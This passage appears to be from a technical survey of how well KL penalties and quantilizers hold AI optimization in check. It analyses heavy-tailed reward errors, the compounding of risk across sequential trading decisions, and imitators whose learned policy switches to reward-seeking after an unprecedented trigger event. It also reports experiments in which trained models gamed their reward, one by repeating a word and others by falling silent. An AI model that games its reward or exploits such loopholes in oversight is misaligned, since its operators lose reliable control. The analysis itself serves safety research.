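Increasing b increases the expected harm. With b = 500 and t = 10^8, the expected harm is about 1,002, and the divergence is still only 0.00012 nats. So for any budget K above zero and any amount of harm, some policy within the budget has a higher expected harm, and the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives no limit here.

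This failure can also occur when the variance is finite. A cost that exceeds x with probability exp(−√x) also averages 2, and all its moments are finite. Raising its expected value to 12 takes about 0.01 nats at t = 10^6, and less at higher thresholds. The actions involved have a base probability of about exp(−1000), which is still relevant because a language model can give a single odd response of ordinary length an even lower probability.

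Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. The policy multiplies the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on that response's reward. Responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities, so this adds no further KL divergence.

Capping the cost restores a bound on its expected value, but that bound may be too high to be useful. Suppose the firm can lose at most 1,000,000, so any higher Pareto cost counts as 1,000,000. A KL budget of 0.01 nats still permits an expected cost above 500, compared with 2 under the base.

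The quantilizer's bound of k/q needs only a finite average cost k. For the Pareto cost and q = 0.01, it is 200. The true worst case is lower, because the most expensive 1% of actions average 20. This quantilizer is 4.605 nats from its base, yet it is far safer than the policy at 0.00012 nats, whose expected cost is 1,002. The best-of-n bound of nk also survives. (If k itself is infinite, even imitation has no guarantee.)

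Rényi budgets can help too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a Rényi budget of any order above 1 gives a finite limit when the tail falls like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. The Pareto cost here needs an order above 2, so a chi-squared budget, which corresponds to order 2, narrowly fails.

### Whether training would find such a policy

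Theorem 1 proves that a bad policy exists within the budget, not that training will reach it. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty coefficient, both the reward and the divergence would more likely grow without limit. They think training is more likely to reach such a policy when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hit a target.

In one experiment, researchers produced this failure deliberately. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, using a reward model to stand in for true utility, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the response contained the word "the". The training software adjusted the penalty towards a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion.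 The researchers note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

Clipping has a drawback for a trading agent because financial returns are heavy-tailed. An agent whose profit score has a ceiling and a floor has no incentive to increase gains beyond the ceiling or limit losses beyond the floor. Clipping also does nothing about harms that the score leaves out.

### What light tails guarantee

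By Theorem 2, if a quantity is light-tailed under the base, limiting the KL divergence also limits how far the quantity's average can rise, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The quantity doesn't have to be independent of other quantities. For the exponential cost with average 2, a budget of 0.01 nats keeps the expected cost at or below 2.30, and raising it to 12 takes at least 3.2 nats.

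The same theorem underlies what Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose true utility V is light-tailed but errors make the proxy U heavy-tailed. A policy with almost no divergence from the base policy can then achieve an enormous proxy score with no gain in true utility, which is the catastrophe the term refers to. A heavy-tailed hidden harm is worse, because true utility can then fall without limit.

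In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong version, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which version applies.

Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. Let U = V + X, where X is the error. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no maximum and U is continuous, then expected true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty falls to zero. Independence is what makes this work, because the Boltzmann weight splits into two factors:

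exp(βU) = exp(βV) × exp(βX)

The policy therefore reweights V as if the designers had scored V directly. For example, suppose V and X are Gaussian with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At β = 1 the average score rises by 5, of which 4 is true utility.

This argument holds only if exp(βX) has a finite average at every β, which the definition of a light tail doesn't guarantee. If the error is exponentially distributed with mean 2, the policy is undefined for β ≥ 0.5, and true utility in the example rises by only 2 as β approaches 0.5.

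### Quantilizing as q goes to zero

Kwa and colleagues also study a system that samples from the base distribution but keeps only actions scoring at least t. This is a quantilizer with q equal to the base probability of scoring at least t, so q approaches zero as t rises.

Suppose V is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an independent error X is added to it. An action with V = 1 reaches the threshold t if its error is at least t − 1, while an action with V = 0 needs an error of at least t. If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and t = 10, an error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as an error of at least 10. With the Pareto error, it is only 1.23 times as likely, and this ratio falls toward 1 as t grows. The next table gives the share of selected actions with V = 1.

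| q | Pareto error | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.625 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.011 | 55% | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 50.5% | 98.6% |

Mild selection works well even with the Pareto error, but strong selection loses almost all of the gain. Under strong selection, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error, so it provides almost no information about V.

Theorem 5 proves this in general when X and V are independent, V has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than X, and X is subexponential. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when two independent draws have a huge sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Under these conditions, the average of V among selected actions returns to its base average as t grows. Theorem 6 covers independent errors for which the probability of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible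 compared with that of exceeding t, as it does for a Gaussian. In that case, if V has a finite average but no maximum, its average among selected actions grows without limit.

Theorem 5 is consistent with the quantilizer bound, even though the bound diverges as q goes to zero. In the Pareto example at q = 0.0001, the selected actions have an average score of about 199.5, nearly all of it error. The error is never negative and averages 2 under the base, so it counts as an unknown cost with k = 2. The bound k/q is about 19,800, which guarantees a true value of at least about −19,600. The actual average of V is 0.505, well above that guarantee.

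Both figures are correct. The bound allows for cases in which the highest-scoring actions are terrible, which the independence assumption rules out. A designer who doesn't know whether the errors are independent of true utility can rely only on the bound.

Kwa and colleagues simulated the same effect with best-of-N, for N from 1 to 65,536. True utility rose steadily when the error was Gaussian. In five of the six cases with lognormal or Student-t errors, both heavy-tailed, it rose until N reached roughly 100 to 1,000, then began to decline. With a Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, best-of-N never significantly increased true utility.

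*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to true utility with a maximum. As N grows, the average true utility of best-of-N approaches that maximum under independent Gaussian error, but plateaus below it under Laplace error, which has exponential tails. Under heavy-tailed error, the average eventually returns to that of the base distribution, though this can require a large N. In the paper's simulations using Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom, average true utility did not decline up to N = 512, although the theorem implies that it eventually must.

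### The 2024 tests of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of at most 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat, a test closer to how developers use reward models.

They compared the scores with Gaussian and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in the sample to estimate how slowly the tail falls. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should stabilize as the cut-off for "largest" changes. The Pythia scores looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Its scores on Llama's responses looked approximately Gaussian, and the Hill estimate never stabilized.

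Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so another experiment used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding adversarial inputs, to search for high-scoring sequences. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, far from the large reward gains at small KL divergence that Theorem 1 describes.

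The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. A finite set of sequences can't strictly have a heavy tail, but a heavy-tailed distribution may still describe the scores well over the range they cover. Light-tailed scores only suggest that the error is light-tailed too. They are even weaker evidence about harm the score doesn't measure, since a response with an ordinary score can do enormous harm.

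### Errors that depend on true utility

The reassuring Theorems 4 and 6 assume that error and true utility are independent, while Theorems 1 to 3 do not. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. Earlier experiments had found that strong optimization lowers true utility, even though reward models looked light-tailed in tests. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence explains this, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike.

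Weaker assumptions that sound sufficient can fail. In their counterexample, V is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but very high scores come almost entirely from that middle band, so selection can't push V beyond 1. (They give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because within the band a higher V still makes a high score easier to reach.)

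Strong selection can also give a worse result than no selection. Gui and colleagues prove that if a Gaussian error has its largest variance at a low level of true utility, strong selection drives average true utility towards that level. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which a heavy-tailed discrepancy is linked to the goal so that optimization pushes the goal towards zero. The goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone doesn't determine the damage.

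The forum version of the theorems, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, says the independence assumption was probably the weakest part of the previous post in its series. The forum version also offers no guarantee when true utility is heavy-tailed. A commenter on the post expected both error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed, and concluded that almost any outcome is possible without independence.

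### Measurements from 2026

Reward models still show little sign of heavy tails on ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. For most of their experiments, the researchers had to create heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to a power of up to 10.

But optimization can reach parts of the tail that sampling misses. Another experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to find token sequences that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, would score highly. The reward model received only the response, not the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than a Gaussian's, and a Rényi penalty of order 4 reduced the effect. A tail heavier than a Gaussian's isn't necessarily heavy in the sense of Theorem 1, but the result weakens any assurance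 based on ordinary samples.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But by "heavy" they mean that many responses score close to 1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, so their estimates are not evidence of the unbounded errors in Theorem 1. A Boltzmann policy's effective quantile fraction falls most slowly as β grows when the tail is heavy in their sense.

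Gui and colleagues measured the relation between score and true utility directly. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt and tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, from five tasks with checkable answers and 13 reward models. In six combinations, all on the same programming task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. One of the six used a 7B Starling model, the same size as the one that had looked light-tailed in 2024. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the rate of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points.

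They also tested which measurements could predict where limiting N would help. Given one random case where it helped and one where it didn't, the correctness of top-scoring responses could be used to tell which was which 98% of the time. The figure was 97% for the model's overall accuracy at ranking responses, but only 36% for the spread of scores in the upper tail, which is worse than guessing. A developer who examines only the shape of the score distribution may therefore learn very little about the danger.

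Even the better measurement is unlikely to detect a rare disaster. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the average result of best-of-N by at most Nδ times the range of true utility. If the market crash makes up the top-scoring millionth of the base distribution, it can change the average at N = 32 by at most 0.000032 of that range, and a test with 32 responses per prompt would almost certainly miss it.

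## Many decisions in a row

A trading system makes thousands of decisions, and the limits so far each cover only one. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses every action in a sequence separately, each time from the top tenth of what a person might do at that point. Each action is then at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. (The market's responses also enter this product, but they are equally likely under both policies once the actions are fixed, so they cancel in the ratio.) After T steps, the density ratio of a sequence can therefore reach

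(1/q)^T = q^(−T)

Suppose a whole sequence of actions drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market. With q = 0.1, the upper bound on the crash probability is 1 in 10,000 after two steps and 1 in 100 after four. After six steps it is 1, so it no longer rules anything out. With q = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after three steps.

A simple example reaches this limit. A human trader sells a large block of shares on one day in ten, at random, and the market crashes only if the trader does so six days in a row. The chance of this over any given six days is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If a large sale is always the day's most profitable action, it makes up the entire top tenth from which the quantilizer samples, so the quantilizer sells every day and the crash is certain. An auditor who checked any single day would see only a sale that the human trader makes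 about once every two weeks.

A quantilizer that chooses one action at a time is a plain maximizer whenever the best action at each step has a base probability of at least q. Taylor's 2016 paper identified the general problem, which MIRI summarizes as ordinary quantilizers behaving poorly in repeated games.

### One draw for the whole plan

The system can avoid this compounding by quantilizing once, over whole policies, each of which specifies what to do in every situation. The system ranks the policies by expected total profit and draws one from the top tenth of the base distribution. No policy becomes more than ten times as likely, so no sequence of events does either, however long it is. In the six-day example, the crash probability is at most one in 100,000.

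The system gives up a lot of profit for this. It makes 2.2 large sales on average over the six days, compared with 0.6 for the human trader and six for the step-by-step quantilizer. It also has to sample complete policies and predict how each would turn out before making the first trade. Bad predictions would reduce its profit but wouldn't weaken the limit.

When a system quantilizes over a whole sequence of decisions, the gain per decision shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Suppose each day's profit is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution and independent of other days. Over 100 days, the total is roughly Gaussian with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2.9, so the top tenth of totals averages about 55, or 0.55 a day. A system that quantilizes each day separately averages 0.95 a day.

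A better algorithm can't remove this tradeoff. Any policy that averages 0.95 a day must have a KL divergence of at least 2 nats a day, or about 200 nats over 100 days. Since KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the largest density ratio, some sequence must have a ratio above 10^86.

The designers could also keep the step-by-step method and choose a larger q. To hold the ratio for a whole sequence of T steps to 100, they need q = 100^(−1/T). That gives q = 0.46 for six steps and 0.995 for a thousand. At 0.995, the system only avoids the worst 0.5% of actions at each step.

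### Costs that add up and costs that combine

Quantilizing each decision separately is much safer if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision. Suppose there are N independent episodes, each with an expected hidden harm of k under the base distribution. The single-decision theorem limits the expected harm of each episode to k/q, so the expected total is at most Nk/q. The expected total under the base distribution is Nk, so quantilizing still multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q.

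The total can still become too high to accept. Suppose that each episode has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the expected number of crashes is at most 0.1 over 1,000 episodes and at most 1 over 10,000 episodes. An owner who will accept a 1% chance of any crash over the system's lifetime can use q = 0.01 for 100 episodes. For 10,000 episodes, the same calculation gives q = 1, which means sampling from the base distribution with no optimization.

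When the cost depends on a combination of N episodes, its expected value can grow by a factor of q^(−N). Taylor illustrated this with a game in which the system picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum. The base distribution is uniform for both numbers. If the system quantilizes each number separately with q = 1/8, both always lie between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, so the expected cost rises 64-fold if only those pairs are costly. If the system instead quantilizes the pair once with q = 1/8, it selects pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The same expected cost then rises only eightfold, but the average sum falls from 1.875 to 1.667.

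In intermediate cases, the total cost is a sum of non-negative terms that each depend on at most m episodes. Quantilizing each episode separately then multiplies the total by at most q^(−m), however many episodes there are. For harms that require two particular decisions to coincide, m = 2, so q = 0.1 gives a factor of at most 100. To rely on this bound, the designers would have to know that no harm requires a combination of more than m decisions, which is hard to know about a cost they can't write down.

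Taylor gave an extreme example in which the harm depends on the whole sequence of actions. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution chooses each with probability one half. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. A policy could write a dangerous AI program this way without ever making either trade more than twice as likely as the base distribution does. If the designers assumed that harms add up across minutes, they would conclude that this policy is at most twice as harmful as random trading, but the density ratio for the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000.

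Quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't produce this program if the system ranked trades by that minute's profit. But if it ranked them by their expected effect on profits over the whole period, and the program would eventually raise those profits, then q = 0.5 would let the system choose every bit. The scoring method therefore affects how likely the worst case is, although the q^(−T) bound is the same for both.

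### KL budgets per token and per lifetime

KL divergence adds up over steps instead of multiplying. A sequence's density ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The KL divergence is the average of that sum over the sequences that the policy produces. For models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, Cohen and colleagues state that the lifetime divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

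Even a small KL divergence per token soon adds up to a large total. The next table assumes 0.01 nats per token and a disaster that the base model causes in one response out of a million, whatever the response's length. The last column gives the exact limit on the probability of disaster for any policy with that total divergence.

| Tokens in the response | Total KL divergence (nats) | Limit on disaster probability |
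|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.76 |
| 1,382 | 13.82 | 1 (vacuous) |

Over 1,000 tokens, the budget of 0.00036 nats that keeps the disaster probability below one in 10,000 comes to only 0.00000036 nats per token.

A policy can use up such a budget without taking any single action that looks unusual. Suppose a trader makes 1,000 small trades, each equally likely to be a purchase or a sale under the base distribution, and the market crashes if at least 575 are sales. Under the base distribution, this happens about once in a million runs. A policy that sells 57% of the time makes no choice more than 1.14 times as likely as the base distribution does, and its KL divergence is just under 0.01 nats per trade, but it crashes the market in about 39% of runs.

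A lifetime budget limits slow drift but not sudden jumps. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can use all of it on one token that the base would almost never choose. A cap of 0.01 nats on every token prevents that jump but allows the slow drift in the trading example. Developers who want to prevent both need both limits. A reported divergence is also hard to interpret unless you know whether it covers a token, a response or a whole deployment.

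A policy's average divergence can also be small even if the policy departs far from the base in rare circumstances. Suppose a policy copies the base exactly, except that in one run out of 1,000 it sees a certain piece of news and then departs from the base by 1,000 nats. Its average divergence is only 1 nat. Cohen and colleagues, whose main theorem concerns a lifetime budget, avoid this problem by taking the highest divergence over everything the system might observe, which for this policy is 1,000 nats.

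For a Boltzmann policy, choosing whole plans instead of single steps may not help. If the steps are independent and a plan's score U is the sum of its steps' scores, exp(βU) is the product of the exponentials for the steps, so both methods give the same policy at the same β. That policy's effective quantile fraction is the product of the fractions for the steps. With uniform scores and β = 10, each step's fraction is 0.1, so the simple limit on the crash becomes vacuous after six steps, as it did for the step-by-step quantilizer.

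### Choosing a state and staying there

Independent episodes are a special case, because a trading system's early decisions usually affect the situations it faces later. The system can therefore steer itself into a position where even ordinary behaviour is dangerous. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

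The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* first wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all the states with a high observed reward, goes there, and stays forever. The state it picks may be corrupt, meaning that its observed reward is false, but this risk doesn't compound because only this one random choice matters.

The paper's guarantee on average true reward requires four assumptions about the environment:

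- The number of corrupt states has a known upper limit.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never fall into a trap.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For example, at least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

The paper acknowledges that real problems seldom let an agent stay wherever it wants. The assumption about traps is even more restrictive for safety, because it excludes every disaster from which the agent can't recover. The guarantee therefore wouldn't protect a firm that could go bankrupt in a crash. It also covers only the long-run average, so harm during the initial wandering doesn't count.

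Because the agent has no trusted base distribution and relies on there being few corrupt states, it matters whether it randomizes over states or over actions. In one of the paper's examples, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one with a slightly higher observed reward. A softmax policy (a Boltzmann policy with a uniform base over actions) spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent, which randomizes over states, chooses between the two with equal probability.

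Sampling from high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason if the designers give all policies equal weight, because thousands of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. A trusted base that rarely visits that state would prevent this. The paper's general version doesn't use a trusted base. Instead, it looks for policies whose rewards come from separate groups of states, and favours policies that draw on larger groups. It drops the assumption that the agent can stay put, and assumes only that each fixed policy settles into a long-run pattern of visits that doesn't depend on the starting state.

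The resulting guarantee is often weak. For instance, an agent that must spend nine tenths of its time travelling between rewarding states can't guarantee an average true reward above 0.1. The method also has to evaluate every fixed policy, and the paper describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

### Limiting visits to each state

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, studies a design that keeps the trusted base and limits how often the system visits each state compared with it. The hidden cost is a non-negative penalty for being in a state, and the penalties add up over time. Let v_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later times discounted, and let v_γ(s) be the same share under the base policy. If the base's average penalty is k, then the expected penalty under π is at most k times the largest ratio of these shares. The quantilal policy is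 the one that maximizes

E_π[U] − k × max_s (v_π(s)/v_γ(s))

This is the guaranteed value E_Q[U] − k/q from the single-decision case, with the largest ratio of visits in place of 1/q. If the system could choose any pattern of visits, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states, but in an MDP it can choose only patterns that some sequence of actions produces.

In the six-day example, suppose the state records how many large sales have occurred in a row and whether the market has crashed. If the policy visits the crash state at most ten times as often as the base does, it doesn't matter how many steps lead to that state. This limit also doesn't restrict choices that don't affect the state. If a thousand differently worded orders have the same effect on the market, the policy can always use the same wording, even though this would greatly raise the density ratio of its action sequence.

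The best policy needs only the current state and the time. With geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it needs only the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. An earlier result showed that a computer can approximate this policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy extends this to an exact solution, also under geometric discounting.

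This design allows the environment to contain traps. If the base policy seldom falls into one, the limit on visits applies to the trap as it does to any other state. But the environment must have finitely many states, the system must always know which state it is in, and the designers must know the probabilities of moving between states. The hidden cost must also depend only on the state, so the state must record everything in the past that could matter. To cover Taylor's example of the program spelled out in trades, the state would have to include the contents of the file. A file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, so an algorithm whose work grows with the number of states could never finish.

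## Errors in the base distribution

Every bound so far compares the system with the distribution it samples from. In practice, this is usually a model trained on records of what people did, and such a model makes mistakes. Let ε be the probability that the model gives to harmful actions those people would never take. The 1/q theorem still holds, but only relative to the model. A quantilizer can raise the probability of harm to ε/q, and if the harmful actions score highest, harm is certain once q ≤ ε.

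Suppose human traders never crash the market, but a model of them crashes it once in 1,000 decisions. The designers have studied the traders and cautiously assume a rate of one in a million.

| q | Limit the designers calculate | Limit that actually holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 (vacuous) |

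A KL budget is less sensitive to this mistake, because its limit depends on the logarithm of the base rate. With a budget of one nat, the limit rises from 9.5% to 22%, though even 9.5% was too weak to be much use.

The designers could test the model itself, but they would need about three million sampled decisions without a crash to be 95% confident that its crash rate is below one in a million. Someone would also have to recognize every sampled decision that would cause a crash. In general, to be 95% confident that a quantilizer with quantile fraction q has a risk below τ, they need about 3/(qτ) samples, all of them harmless.

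### Why the training loss doesn't show the error

Training an imitator minimizes KL(trusted‖model), which heavily penalizes missing things that people do but barely penalizes adding things they don't do. If the model in the example takes its extra 0.001 probability proportionally from all the ordinary trades, its divergence is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats.

More generally, let G be the KL divergence of the trusted people's behavior from the model's. If people never cause the harm, the data-processing inequality limits the model's rate of harm to 1 − exp(−G), which is about G when G is small. A quantilizer's risk is then at most about G/q. Guaranteeing at most one crash in 10,000 at q = 0.01 therefore requires G to be at most 10^-6 nats. Designers can't determine G from the training loss, because the loss also includes the unpredictability of the people's behavior. For language models, G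 also adds up over tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, a 700-token response has a G of 0.7 nats, which allows a harm rate of up to about 50%.

Cohen and colleagues state the problem as a proposition that KL(system‖trusted) can be infinite however close the system and the trusted people each are to the model. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The trading example proves the proposition. A system that copies the model has zero divergence from it, and the people are 0.001 nats from the model, but KL(system‖trusted) is infinite because the copy sometimes does something the people never do.

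The infinite value is a little misleading, since it would appear even if the copy crashed the market only once in a trillion decisions. The error does practical damage when optimization amplifies it. A policy only 0.1 nats from the model could crash the market 3.7% of the time.

Bounds on the largest density ratio do multiply. If the model takes no action more than M times as often as people do, a quantilizer built on the model takes no action more than M/q times as often as people do. But ordinary training doesn't limit M, and in this example M is infinite.

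### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

It would be natural to expect more data to solve this. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues explains why it may not, even for an ideal learner. Their imitator considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrator. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations get more weight. The imitator updates these weights as it sees more of the demonstrator's actions, and predicts by averaging over the programs. (This is Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can run exactly.)

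The proof finds a cheap way to depart from the demonstrator:

1. Choose an event that has never happened and is simple to describe. For the trader, it might be "the year is 2030 or later".
2. Take any program in the imitator's collection. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs, then searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds some target and follows it.
3. The second program is longer by Δ bits, which describe the event, the utility function, the target and some fixed search code.
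4. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Both programs make the same predictions before the event, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio.
5. Doing this for every program shows that at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight backs the search policy when the event occurs. That policy's density ratio is then at most 2^Δ for any sequence of actions, and its KL divergence is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

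(The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, this makes its stated limit about twice as loose as the proof allows.)

The target can be arbitrarily close to the maximum utility, though a closer target may take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward signal, and that is capable enough to know this. The demonstrators' caution doesn't help, because they have never acted after the event and so have given the imitator no evidence about what they would do then.

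They describe the limit as independent of the amount of training data, which is very nearly right. Only one number in the search code depends on the past, the target multiplied by the imitator's probability for the whole history. If the target is rounded down to make this product a power of two, the code only has to describe the exponent. This takes about 30 bits and a little overhead, even for a history with a probability of 2^(−1,000,000,000). Rounding can lose up to half of the utility, but each further bit of precision halves the loss.

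More data uses up simple events and leaves only more complicated ones to serve as triggers, but this happens very slowly. Proposition 2 shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular time step is an unprecedented event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A patient agent can imitate people until such a time step, because KL divergence adds up over time and imitation adds none. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

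Like the theorem about heavy tails, this theorem shows that a bad policy exists within some budget, but not whether training would find it. It also doesn't give the size of Δ for a realistic agent.

### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly released language model. In their conversations between a teacher and a student, the base version of Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the teacher's base distribution. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the conversation ended after 256 tokens.

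They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a workable setting. Once the teacher discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. So they used the fixed budgets of 10 and 20 nats, raising each gradually to its full value during training. They trained three teachers with 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

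The teachers allowed 20 nats of KL divergence used much of it in the first few replies to establish a pattern of saying nothing. Continuing the pattern then added very little divergence, because Mixtral assigns high probability to silence once a conversation has fallen silent. In the published transcript, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation for another one-time increase in divergence. The teachers allowed 10 nats used almost all of it to move towards silence and succeeded only some of the time.

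Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens halved the average divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the base model better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 84.7%.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a troubled student with silence. They conclude that the trained teachers were probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, even when they were within 10 nats of the model. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted such conversations. The experiment also leaves out a step of the theorem. The theorem relies on reward-seeking itself having a short description, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high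 reward. Silence is also no worse than rude. The result is good evidence that optimization can push a predictive model into a simple pattern its human sources would rarely show, but much weaker evidence that the pattern would be a dangerous plan.

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models at the time were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) reports that researchers, following a 2025 method called DAPO, have since gradually dropped the penalty because it held back performance. Without a penalty or some other cap on divergence, none of the KL limits apply, however good the base is.

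*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the KL penalty by how certain the base model is, which worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems. The paper acknowledges that this weighting doesn't account for a base model that is confidently wrong. The weighting also relaxes the penalty where the base model is uncertain, as an imitator should be after an unprecedented event.

### How many bits a dangerous plan takes

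Picking out a plan that has probability 2^(−L) under the base distribution takes L bits. A quantilizer can be certain to choose that plan once q falls to 2^(−L), and a KL-regularized policy can do the same with a KL divergence of L ln 2 nats from the base distribution.

| Bits | Base probability, and the q that makes it certain | KL cost (nats) | Tokens needed at 0.01 nats each |
|---|---|---|---|
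| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 | 693 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 13.9 | 1,386 |
| 29 | about 1 in 500 million | 20.1 | 2,010 |
| 100 | about 10^-30 | 69 | 6,931 |
| 1,000 | about 10^-301 | 693 | 69,315 |

One objection to quantilizers is that they are just optimizers with a limit on output. Up to a constant number of bits, a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log2(1/q) bits. At q = 0.01, the limit is about 6.6 bits, less than one typed character. Someone who doubts that restricting an AI's output makes it safe would then doubt quantilizers for the same reason.

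The optimizer can match the quantilizer by choosing from a fixed list of samples that a pseudo-random generator draws from the base distribution. If the list is a few times 1/q samples long, it will almost certainly include one from the top q fraction, and specifying that sample's position takes about log2(1/q) bits. The quantilizer can match the optimizer if the base distribution gives short strategies their full share of probability. There are only about 2^n strategies of n bits, so the best of them then has a probability of about 2^(−n), and a quantilizer with q slightly below this will do at least as well.

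The first half holds for any base that a computer can sample from, but the second depends on what the base contains. "Sell everything now" is a very short strategy. If no trader would ever do it and the base is accurate, it has zero probability, and a quantilizer will never choose it, whatever the value of q. An optimizer free to pick any short instruction could choose it. So a quantilizer with a truly human base can be much safer than the comparison suggests. This protection is weaker with a learned base because, by Theorem 1, an ideal imitator gives every simple policy some probability after an unprecedented event. The objection is then roughly right, with Δ as the number of bits.

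How much protection is left depends on how short a dangerous plan can be. A KL limit of 20 nats, or 29 bits, lets a teacher fall silent in nearly every conversation, so silence is a plan of 29 bits or fewer. A plan that has to be spelled out takes far more. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 characters of working code, which the model predicts fairly well, at one bit per character. Its probability is then about 10^-301, too small for any usable q to reach, and it requires about 693 nats, far above the limit of 20. But a limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow the attack after about 70,000 tokens, which a long-running agent will easily produce.

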